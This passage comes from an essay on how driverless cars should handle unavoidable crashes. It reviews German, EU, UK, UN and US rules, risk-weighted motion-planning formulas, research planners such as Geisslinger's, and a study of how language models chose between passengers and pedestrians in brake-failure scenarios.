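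The other main argument is that driverless cars need public acceptance. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, consumers name the choice between passengers and other road users as one of the top issues in deciding whether to adopt them. This is a good reason to find out what the public will tolerate, but a regulator does not have to adopt the rule most people prefer, because many people can live with a rule that was not their first choice.

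The strongest reason not to let the public decide is prejudice. In countries with more economic inequality, Moral Machine visitors treated rich and poor characters less equally. Across the survey, visitors spared criminals less often than dogs. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a survey forced people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but nobody should conclude that the public wants racist cars. A majority can also favour itself without being prejudiced. Where most people drive and few cycle, a popular vote could shift risk onto cyclists.

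Public preferences may also be too unstable to follow, as the answers about age suggest. However, *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports that people's choices in imaginary trolley cases helped predict what they did four to five years later, when other participants' payments were at stake. People therefore seem to have lasting moral leanings, even if their answers also depend on wording. One person can remain more utilitarian than another for years while a differently worded question shifts both their answers. A survey may therefore show which people are more utilitarian without reliably measuring what percentage of the public supports a rule.

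A middle view is that surveys should inform experts without binding them. Awad and colleagues hold a version of this view. They want policymakers to know what the public prefers, but they don't think those preferences should necessarily be the main basis for policy. On the middle view, a preference counts for more if it persists when people are asked in different ways. The preference for saving more lives appears in forced choices, on the sliders, in virtual reality and even when equal treatment is an option, so experts who want to override it need a very good reason. The preference for high-status people largely disappears once people can reject it, so experts can ignore it. When equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians are at risk, the public has no firm preference, so experts are free to decide on other grounds, such as who created the danger.

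Age is the hardest case for this approach, because many people want cars to spare children and German guidelines forbid weighing personal features. Awad and colleagues warn that regulators who refuse children a special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child. They do not say that regulators must therefore grant that status. Regulators' explanation would be more convincing if they published it before such a crash.

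## What laws and official guidelines allow

Germany's ban on giving children special treatment began as a recommendation by an ethics commission in 2017. The commission also recommended other rules on unavoidable accidents, and parliament made some of the rules law in 2021. Manufacturers have to distinguish the law from guidelines because they can lose the permit they need to put a driverless car on the road if they break the law, whereas guidelines bind nobody until a regulator or court relies on them.

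### The German guidelines of 2017

Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the 14-member commission. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The federal transport ministry published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), which contains 20 rules.

One rule requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that following it could sometimes have bad results, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it now and it gives the right result in most cases.

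The ninth rule covers accidents in which the car can only choose between people. It has four parts:

1. The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
2. Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
3. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
4. People involved in creating a risk on the road must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

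The first part is clear, and surveys show wide support for it on gender, though less on age. The other three are hard to combine. Suppose a car heading for three people swerves and kills one person instead. The third part might justify this because fewer people die, but the second part forbids it because it trades one life for three. If the one person was standing on the pavement, the fourth part forbids it too.

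The commission tried to resolve this by separating the time of programming from the time of the crash. When engineers program the car, nobody knows who will be in danger, so a setting that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It contrasted both cases with a 2006 judgment in which the constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. There, the innocent people on board would already have been identifiable, and the state would have treated them only as a means of saving others.

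But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. It called any killing by an automated vehicle wrong.

But the same software operates at both times. A setting that minimises deaths can save the larger group in a crash only by steering towards the smaller one. If the ban on offsetting applies during the crash, the setting has no effect in the cases where it would matter most. The third part would then mainly cover choices that don't single anyone out, such as driving more slowly near a school, braking earlier, or preferring a path likely to cause bruises to one likely to cause deaths. This is probably the best way to read the four parts together, but the commission did not state this reading.

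The condition that risk must fall in equal measure is also stricter than it sounds. A rule of saving the larger group most benefits people who travel in full cars or walk in groups. A cyclist who always rides alone will usually be on the smaller side. If the rule cut most people's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and the cyclist's from 10 to 9, everyone would be safer, but not equally. The commission did not explain whether that would meet the condition.

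Its members also failed to agree about crashes in which several people are already in imminent danger. They thought it seemed reasonable to choose the path that would kill the fewest people, but asked for more research.

The commission held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to die for others, so protecting oneself is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people. Yet the fourth part forbids sacrificing people who are not involved. In one of the commission's examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. The commission used this example to question whether a programmer should make such a decision for somebody else, but did not resolve the case.

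The table applies the guidelines to four crashes.

| Situation | What the guidelines imply |
|---|---|
| The car can spare a pedestrian by hitting an empty parked car | It must hit the parked car |
| The car can spare three people in the road by hitting one on the pavement | It must not swerve |
| Two groups are already in the car's path, and it can spare only one | Unresolved, though saving the larger group seemed reasonable |
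| The car can spare children in the road by driving its passenger off a cliff | Unclear: the passenger has no duty to die, but the car must not sacrifice uninvolved people |

The last answer depends on who counts as uninvolved, a term the commission did not define. Someone on the pavement surely counts, and the driver of an oncoming car probably doesn't. A pedestrian crossing the road could be classed either way.

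The commission explained in another rule why it left so much open. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. The commission argued that engineers cannot readily turn such judgments into general instructions in advance. It concluded that nobody can program a car to handle genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question.

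### The German law of 2021

On 20 May 2021, parliament passed the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), which amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e of the amended Act requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to avoid and reduce harm
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority
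- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when a danger to human life is unavoidable and the only question is whose life

In the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the government said it wanted to take up the ethics commission's main findings, and it repeated the commission's examples of personal characteristics. It said it chose a general rule because any list of particular dilemmas would have gaps.

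Parliament left the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people out of this section. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the wording does not forbid a car from counting lives. The duty to reduce harm somewhat supports counting them.

The German constitution may still prevent the state from approving software that kills one innocent person to save others. The government states in its reasons that any rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and a strict reading of the 2006 judgment would rule out such approval. But German law already distributes chances of survival in advance, for example through the criteria that decide which patient receives a donor organ first, and lawyers do not generally consider this a violation of dignity. The comparison applies well to a choice between two groups already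 in danger, but poorly to a person on the pavement, because organ waiting lists do not involve taking organs from healthy people. The 2006 judgment does not settle either case, because it was about an air force shooting down a plane.

Section 1e does not mention passengers as a group either. Being inside the car is probably not a "personal characteristic", since it only describes where someone is, so the section does not clearly rule out giving passengers priority. Elsewhere, the government's bill defined a safe stop as one that secures the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. Parliament rewrote that definition, and the Act now lists the car's occupants alongside them.

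Checking compliance would be difficult. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, including those on accident avoidance. The bill also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The required data include position, speed, acceleration and the software version, but not the paths that the motion planner rejected or the scores it gave them. An investigator therefore could not tell from the required data alone whether the software had given one person more weight than another.

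A recent reform left the accident-avoidance rule unchanged. The government's bill of January 2026, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), changed section 1e only to let manufacturers use an EU approval in place of the German operating permit. Parliament adopted the bill in March without further changes to that section. It became law on 12 May 2026, according to the updated text of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the ordinance on approving and operating driverless vehicles. Cars with EU approval must still meet the technical requirements in section 1e, so the ban on weighing personal characteristics also applies to them.

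### From dilemmas to shares of risk

An independent group of 14 experts took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They treated a dilemma as the extreme case of distributing risk, which a car does all the time. They pointed out that the car may be very unsure what each path will lead to, and that it is hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They therefore concentrated on how crashes are distributed among different kinds of road users over time.

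Their first recommendation is that, at a minimum, no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, should face more danger from automated vehicles than under a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving. This can conflict with minimising deaths. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 10 cyclists and 20 car occupants a year, and that a company could replace them with automated cars that have two possible settings. With the first, 11 cyclists and 2 occupants would die each year. With the second, 6 cyclists and 9 occupants would die. The first setting causes fewer deaths, 13 against 15, but it fails the recommendation because more cyclists would die than do now.

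The fifth recommendation is to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of that time but 15% of the deaths, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if that left less room for other road users. But the total harm to those other groups must not rise above its present level. The experts deny that this values a cyclist's safety more than anyone else's. They say it corrects an imbalance that comes partly from how people drive today.

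Under the sixth recommendation, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the principles on risk throughout the events that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. The experts add that it may be unethical and illegal to let a car actively decide to collide with a particular individual.

This approach is more practical than the German guidelines, because a regulator can measure deaths per hour on the road but can hardly test every imaginable crash. The experts want behaviour in a dilemma to "organically emerge" from the way the car distributes risk, but somebody still has to choose how to weight the risks, and that choice will determine whom the car hits. Engineers have since built algorithms on these principles. The recommendations have no legal force, and the report carries a notice that its views are not necessarily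 those of the European Commission.

### The binding EU rule

The European Commission did adopt a binding rule two years later. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 contains the technical requirements for EU type-approval of fully automated vehicles, which is the process by which an authority certifies a vehicle model for sale. The regulation first applied only to small production runs. A short passage on emergencies requires a vehicle to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to its occupants and other road users. It then adds three conditions:

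- When a danger to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The wording is close to Germany's.
- The system must not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of people inside it.
- The system's strategy for avoiding a collision or softening its effects should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are.

The second condition goes further than the German Act because it directly addresses the choice between passengers and pedestrians. A car may treat both groups equally and need not put pedestrians first. The condition on vulnerability supports protecting an exposed cyclist more than a car occupant protected by an airbag. The EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence adds little, since it mostly leaves vehicle requirements to vehicle regulation.

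### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

Britain judges self-driving cars by their overall safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

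Neither test determines who should bear unavoidable harm. A careful and competent driver keeps a safe distance, slows down when the view is poor and brakes hard in an emergency. Nobody would call a driver careless for not driving off a cliff, and the standard does not settle how to judge a driver who swerves to save three people and kills one. The statement of safety principles could fill this gap. The government called for evidence on it in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so a company preparing for the British market has reason to follow drafts of the statement closely.

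The main question at the United Nations has been whether a car may drive without a driver at all. According to the explanatory notes to the German bill of 2021, a 2018 resolution by the UN's road safety forum treats driverless cars as compatible with the road traffic conventions as long as a person inside or outside the car can deactivate the system. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars that still have a driver, deals more directly with crashes. It requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, but doesn't specify what to do when every option would hurt somebody. A broader regulation covering driverless cars was due for a UN vote in June 2026, and manufacturers will have to check its final text for any rules on unavoidable collisions.

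The United States has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles yet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first ones, according to the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026). Tsipursky urges the agency to make manufacturers identify situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or the safety of people outside the car, and demonstrate what the car will do in them. In its voluntary 2016 guidance, NHTSA went further and asked companies to address ethical conflicts openly, with input from passengers and vulnerable road users, but it dropped that item from its 2017 guidance.

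The rules California adopted in 2018 for deploying driverless cars require a manufacturer to certify that its cars obey traffic law except where breaking it would make the occupants or other road users safer. A manufacturer could therefore let a car cross a solid line to avoid a crash. But the rule does not rank the safety of occupants against that of other road users, and it does not address whether a car may endanger a cyclist to protect its passenger.

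Where regulators have set no priorities, courts may have to judge a car's priorities after a crash. In California, an injured person can argue that a product is defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Courts usually prefer the second test for complicated technology, but under the first, people's predictions about a car could matter directly. In the EU, a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, uses the safety a person is "entitled to expect" as its test. This is a normative standard, so a survey of what people predict a car will do would not show whether the car met it.

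The German commission was more reassuring to manufacturers, comparing crash software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates incorrectly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to minimise such risks.

### Three policies against the rules

The table compares three policies with these texts. "Equal chances" is the 50:50 lottery.

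| Policy | German guidelines | German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | EU type-approval regulation | Britain, UN Regulation 157, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | Barred if it kills someone who was safe; otherwise open | Open | Open | Open |
| Protect passengers first | Barred against uninvolved people; otherwise open | Open | Barred | Open |
| Equal chances | Barred if it might kill someone uninvolved; otherwise open | Not barred for equal numbers; doubtful for unequal ones | Not barred for equal numbers and equal danger; doubtful otherwise | Open |

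None of the binding texts expressly forbids a company to minimise deaths. The legally safest policy would count only the lives of people already in danger, and would never steer the car at somebody on the pavement. That would respect what the German guidelines specify and avoid the strongest constitutional objection. A difficulty arises under the EU regulation when a car can save its five passengers only by hitting one pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could argue that the car was programmed to put the passengers' lives above hers. The company could reply that it counted every life equally and would have sacrificed a lone passenger to save five pedestrians. That reply is convincing only if the software does treat both cases the same way.

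A policy of protecting passengers first is the riskiest of the three in Europe, because the EU regulation rules it out for any vehicle that needs EU type-approval. The regulation has no exception for giving passengers only slightly more weight, whatever the moral case for doing so. A company could still lawfully protect its passengers with better seat belts or more cautious driving, since these do not shift the danger onto anyone else. In the United States, no federal standard or California deployment rule stops a company from favouring its passengers, but the company would have to defend that choice to a jury if a pedestrian died.

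Giving each side an equal chance fully complies with the ban on using personal characteristics, because a random choice ignores everything about the victims. It fits the duty to reduce harm much less well. When the groups differ in size, more people die on average under a lottery than if the car spared the larger group, and a German regulator could reasonably ask how such a system "aims to reduce harm". This objection doesn't apply when one person is at risk on each side and each would certainly die if not spared. If the passenger would probably survive the crash and the cyclist would not, a lottery would also ignore the cyclist's greater vulnerability, which the system should consider under the EU regulation. The rules therefore allow a lottery mainly as a tie-breaker, after the car has compared how likely each person is to be hurt and how badly.

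## How to write the policy into driving software

A motion planner chooses a path by comparing numbers. Somebody therefore has to turn lawmakers' written rules, such as "do not put passengers' lives above those of people outside the car", into a formula that scores paths. Some engineers think this is unnecessary, because a car that drives well enough will never have to choose who gets hurt.

### Whether a careful car ever has to choose

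David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He argues that, in theory, a driverless car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent a crash. Engineers have said similar things for at least ten years. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's parent company Alphabet, who said that in millions of miles the company's cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) also rejects dilemmas as a method, arguing that the cases are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy.

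The engineers are right that good driving prevents most dilemmas, but it cannot prevent all of them. A car that slows down wherever its view is poor will seldom have only bad options left. It still cannot stop a truck from ramming it or a child from running out between parked cars. Waymo's cars still have crashes that hurt people, though far fewer than human drivers do.

A car distributes risk on every trip, even if it never meets a dilemma. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) credit this point to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argued that how a car brakes, how closely it follows and how it passes a cyclist are moral choices about risk.

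Speed is the clearest case of a moral choice made before an emergency. Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans when a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead. If the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops just in time from 40 km/h. From 50 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. Driving at 40 instead of 50 adds 18 seconds per kilometre to the passengers' trip. So whoever set the speed for that street had already decided how to trade the passengers' time against the pedestrian's safety, even though the car only braked in the emergency.

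In Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars*, a Stanford researcher says manufacturers generally say they program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. One of their tools is responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical model from 2017. Chen and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing that a car's own decisions will not create a dangerous situation, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Critics think its assumptions about other road users are too simple. If a pedestrian does something the model does not allow for, the car may not be at fault, but it still has to take some path.

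De Freitas and several engineers later proposed judging cars by whether they are safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*. The list is sensible for testing ordinary driving, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable distance from a cyclist when there is a truck on the other side.

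In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer and colleagues (2025) asked 274 philosophers to judge ordinary driving. In one story, a parent driving a child to school meets a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up, and either arrives on time or has a minor crash. The philosophers also read a similar story about taking a cat to the vet. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the driver's conduct 2.73 points higher when the driver obeyed the traffic rule, but only 1.08 points higher when the trip ended well. The effect of the driver's character was in between. Philosophers who leaned towards utilitarianism did not give significantly more weight to the outcome than the others did.

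If people judge cars in the same way, a planner should have a separate penalty for breaking traffic rules, so that it doesn't break them whenever doing so would slightly lower the estimated risk. The evidence for this is limited, partly because the drivers were human. The differences between versions of the cat story also explained very little of the variation in the ratings, so the findings rest mainly on one case involving a yellow light. Finally, the philosophers knew how each trip had ended, whereas a planner has only probabilities.

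### How a path gets its score

Once the software has predicted where everyone might go, a planner that takes account of risk scores each path in four steps:

1. It calculates each person's probability of being in a collision if the car takes this path.
2. It estimates how severe the harm to that person would be, from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible).
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get that person's risk.
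4. It combines everyone's risks into one cost, and usually adds costs for discomfort and delay.

The first two steps are mostly technical. The fourth step contains the policy, because the planner can make different choices from the same risks depending on how it combines them.

Suppose a car with one passenger cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. The table gives invented figures for three paths. Each risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm.

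| Path | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Swerve to the barrier | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Brake and swerve partly | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A planner that minimises total risk swerves to the barrier, which is the utilitarian choice when it is uncertain who will be hurt. A planner that protects the worst-off person picks the path where the higher of the two risks is lowest, so it swerves partway. A planner that makes the two risks as equal as possible also swerves partway.

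A company can put one side first by multiplying the passenger's risk by a weight, *w*. The costs of the three paths are then:

- brake in lane: 0.01*w* + 0.20
- swerve to the barrier: 0.15*w* + 0.01
- brake and swerve partly: 0.09*w* + 0.08

The barrier has the lowest total as long as *w* is below about 1.17. Between 1.17 and 1.5 the partial swerve has the lowest, and above 1.5 the car brakes in its lane and leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.20. The totals are so close that a mild priority for passengers is enough to change the decision, whereas the earlier case of the motorcyclist required a weight above ten.

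The EU type-approval regulation does not allow a *w* above 1. A car in Europe could still swerve partly, as long as it did so to protect whoever was worst off and would do the same if the passenger and pedestrian changed places. A rule to always brake in lane would produce the same path as a *w* of 2, even if its author did not mean to favour passengers.

Some policies have to be written as hard constraints rather than weights. If a company wants its cars never to steer at someone on the pavement, the planner has to discard every path that does so before it compares the rest. A large penalty would not be enough, because a sufficiently large danger to others could outweigh it. Deontological rules generally become constraints like this in software, whereas utilitarian rules set the weights.

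### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built what they believe is the first planner that follows the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. The code is publicly available.

A neural network predicts other road users' movements. To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision would change each party's speed:

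speed change of A = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × their relative speed

If a two-tonne car at 36 km/h hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 80 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 35 km/h and the car's by about 1.4 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the speed change and the point of impact into a probability of serious injury. Pedestrians and cyclists have a different curve from people inside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues left out age and gender, and they did not try to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

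Four of the five principles go into the cost of the risks:

- **Lowest total.** The planner adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people.
- **Equality.** It takes the difference in risk between every pair of people and averages the differences.
- **Protection of the worst-off.** It finds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path.
- **Responsibility.** It counts part of a person's risk less if that person is responsible for the danger.

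The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may take a path above this limit only if no path is below it. In one of the researchers' examples, the car waits behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit. If every path is over the limit, the planner compares them by risk alone and ignores comfort and delay. The limit is therefore mainly useful before an emergency, because it helps keep the car out of one. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a figure for it. They suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand much better.

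Their version of protecting the worst-off ignores how likely the harm is. With the invented figures, the greatest possible harm is 0.80 for braking in lane, 0.30 for the barrier and 0.50 for the partial swerve, so this version selects the barrier, not the partial swerve. It could also lead a car to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible crash by accepting a high chance of a moderate one. To reduce this problem, the planner raises the greatest harm to a power, which shrinks it relative to the other terms.

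The choice of power can decide who gets hurt. If the first three principles have equal weight and nobody is responsible, a power of 2 gives the barrier a cost of 0.31 and the partial swerve a cost of 0.345, so the car chooses the barrier. With a power of 3, the costs are 0.247 and 0.22, and the car swerves partly. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point. A regulator who wants to know a car's priorities needs to see the whole formula, because cars with the same list of principles can make different choices.

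Similarly, a responsibility discount that sounds moderate can remove most of a pedestrian's protection. If she ran out against a red light and the planner takes 30% off her risk in the simple total, the partial swerve becomes the best path. If it takes off 50%, the car brakes in lane and she bears most of the danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility mainly by working out where each road user could legally be. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner treats that road user as partly responsible. They hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. But the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is safer to discount a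 responsible person's risk only slightly.

They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some made deliberately dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which accounted for only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk at all. Looking at the 100 highest risks in each group, they found that the ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

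This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the planner by the same risk estimates it had minimised. In the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

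### Risk from other people's point of view

A driverless car overtaking in a driver's blind spot may detect plenty of room, but the driver doesn't know it is there and may pull out. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, therefore argue that a planner should estimate the risk from each road user's position, including how unsure that person is about what the car will do next. They criticise an earlier planner by Geisslinger and colleagues for using only the car's view. They also say that it ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt, but this seems wrong, because the planner estimates harm separately for each party.

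Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planner settings. The egoistic setting minimised the risk as seen from the car, the altruistic setting the risk as seen by everyone else, and the collective setting the average of the two. The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios of T-junctions, merging lanes and an American highway.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in total risk. But the collective planner's total risk was never higher than the egoistic planner's in any comparison. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

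The settings also produced visibly different driving. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. But considering other people does not always make a car slower. At a merge, the collective car moved into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and dropped back to a larger gap when they did not.

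The altruistic result shows that priority for people outside the car needs a limit, just as priority for passengers does. A planner that gives passengers no weight will expose them to a large danger for a trivial benefit to somebody else. With the invented figures, it would choose the barrier even if hitting it were certain to kill the passenger.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Nobody has a good model of what other road users know about a driverless car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand at three levels. As in the earlier tests, the other vehicles did not react to the car, so surprised drivers never braked or swerved, although such reactions are much of the reason surprising people is dangerous. The scenarios also involve only vehicles, and the results may differ for pedestrians.

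### When the estimates are wrong

Suppose the passenger's true risk at the barrier is 0.17 instead of 0.15. The total for the barrier is then 0.18, and the partial swerve becomes the better path. No camera or crash model can reliably detect a difference of 0.02 in the half-second before a collision. If the error in each total has a standard deviation of 0.02, the planner ranks the barrier and the partial swerve in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

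A mistake of this kind adds only 0.01 to the total risk, which hardly matters to a utilitarian, but it raises the pedestrian's risk from 0.01 to 0.08. If the car protects the worst-off person instead, errors in the estimates are less likely to change its choice here. The risk to whoever is worse off is 0.09 on the partial swerve and 0.15 at the barrier, so the estimates would have to be wrong by 0.06 to reverse it.

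Errors that are always in the same direction are worse, because they act as a hidden weight. If the planner overestimates every risk to passengers by 20%, the car behaves as if *w* were 1.2 and swerves partly. If it underestimates every risk to pedestrians by 40%, the car behaves as if *w* were 1.67 and brakes in its lane. A company could therefore show a regulator a formula with *w* set to 1 and still sell a car that favors its passengers over pedestrians.

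The same thing can happen with personal characteristics. Chen and colleagues mention studies that found significant differences in how well software detects pedestrians of different genders or races. A car protects some people less if it detects them later than others, even if its cost function doesn't include gender or race. Checking the cost function is therefore not enough to enforce the ban on using such characteristics.

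Sometimes the planner never gets a usable estimate. Chen and colleagues recount a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an Uber test car detected a pedestrian about six seconds before hitting her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, so it could not plan a reasonable way to avoid her, and different weights in the cost function would not have saved her. Even in simulation, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction network often produced physically impossible movements with too much confidence, and they had to replace those predictions with a simpler method.

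A company can test whether small errors in the car's estimates change its choice by simulating each emergency many times with slightly different estimates. If the choice changes from run to run, the company should not describe it as the car's policy. It should improve the sensors, or change how the car drives beforehand so that the emergency becomes less common.

### When the car learns to drive from data

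When a single neural network does most of the driving, the finished car may contain no formula to inspect and no number for the weight given to a passenger or a pedestrian, so its priorities depend on how the company trained it.

In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recordings of human drivers. If those drivers passed cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare, the car will tend to do the same, and it will pick up their habit of protecting themselves. The recordings also contain very few emergencies, so the car's behaviour in one is partly extrapolated from quite different situations.

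In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions in simulation and receives a score for the result. The formula is used again in this score, because somebody has to decide how many points the car loses for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a wall or arriving late. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys ethical challenges and autonomous vehicles* that such design choices, including the functions that set which outcomes the car favours, are morally far more important than trolley cases. Even a perfectly fair score does not guarantee a fair car, because the network may learn a shortcut that works in the simulator and fails on the road, or it may rarely practise the situations where the penalties matter.

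Waymo uses this general kind of training. In Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, the company's co-chief executive describes how it trains its driving AI with simulations and "critic" models, which judge how well the AI drives. If a critic learned its standards from human ratings, its weights may be as hard to interpret as the driving AI's.

A company that trains its driving software on data can build in a policy in three ways. It can choose the training examples, for instance by leaving out drivers who crowd cyclists. It can write the weights into the training score. It can add a separate check that predicts the risk of each path the network proposes and rejects any path above a limit. The third is the most useful to a regulator, because the check is small enough to read and works even if the network has learned unexpected behavior. However,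 the check can only reject paths, so the network still selects among the remaining ones based on its own priorities.

### Language models as drivers

Some research groups have gone further and used a large language model to drive, both in simulation and in real cars. A language model can explain its choice in words, and it already has moral leanings that no car company chose.

Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024. They told each model to act as the decision-maker of a car whose brakes had failed. The car could swerve into a concrete barrier, endangering its passengers, or carry on into the pedestrians ahead. They created 13,122 scenarios by combining every value of nine features, such as the size of each group, the share of young people and women in it, and its risk of death.

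Two of the models, Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini, saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. Only GPT-4's choices varied enough for a detailed statistical analysis. The models were far more one-sided than the human visitors to the Moral Machine, who had only a slight preference for saving pedestrians.

The scenarios used by Xu and colleagues contradict their interpretation of this as a tendency to minimise overall harm. Multiplying each group's size by its risk of death gives the expected number of deaths. In 19 of every 81 combinations (23%), saving the pedestrians leads to more expected deaths than saving the passengers, so a model that always saves pedestrians makes the non-utilitarian choice. It is also hard to tell why the models chose to save the pedestrians, because that option always came first and always meant swerving. A model biased towards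 first options or against staying on course would have given the same answers.

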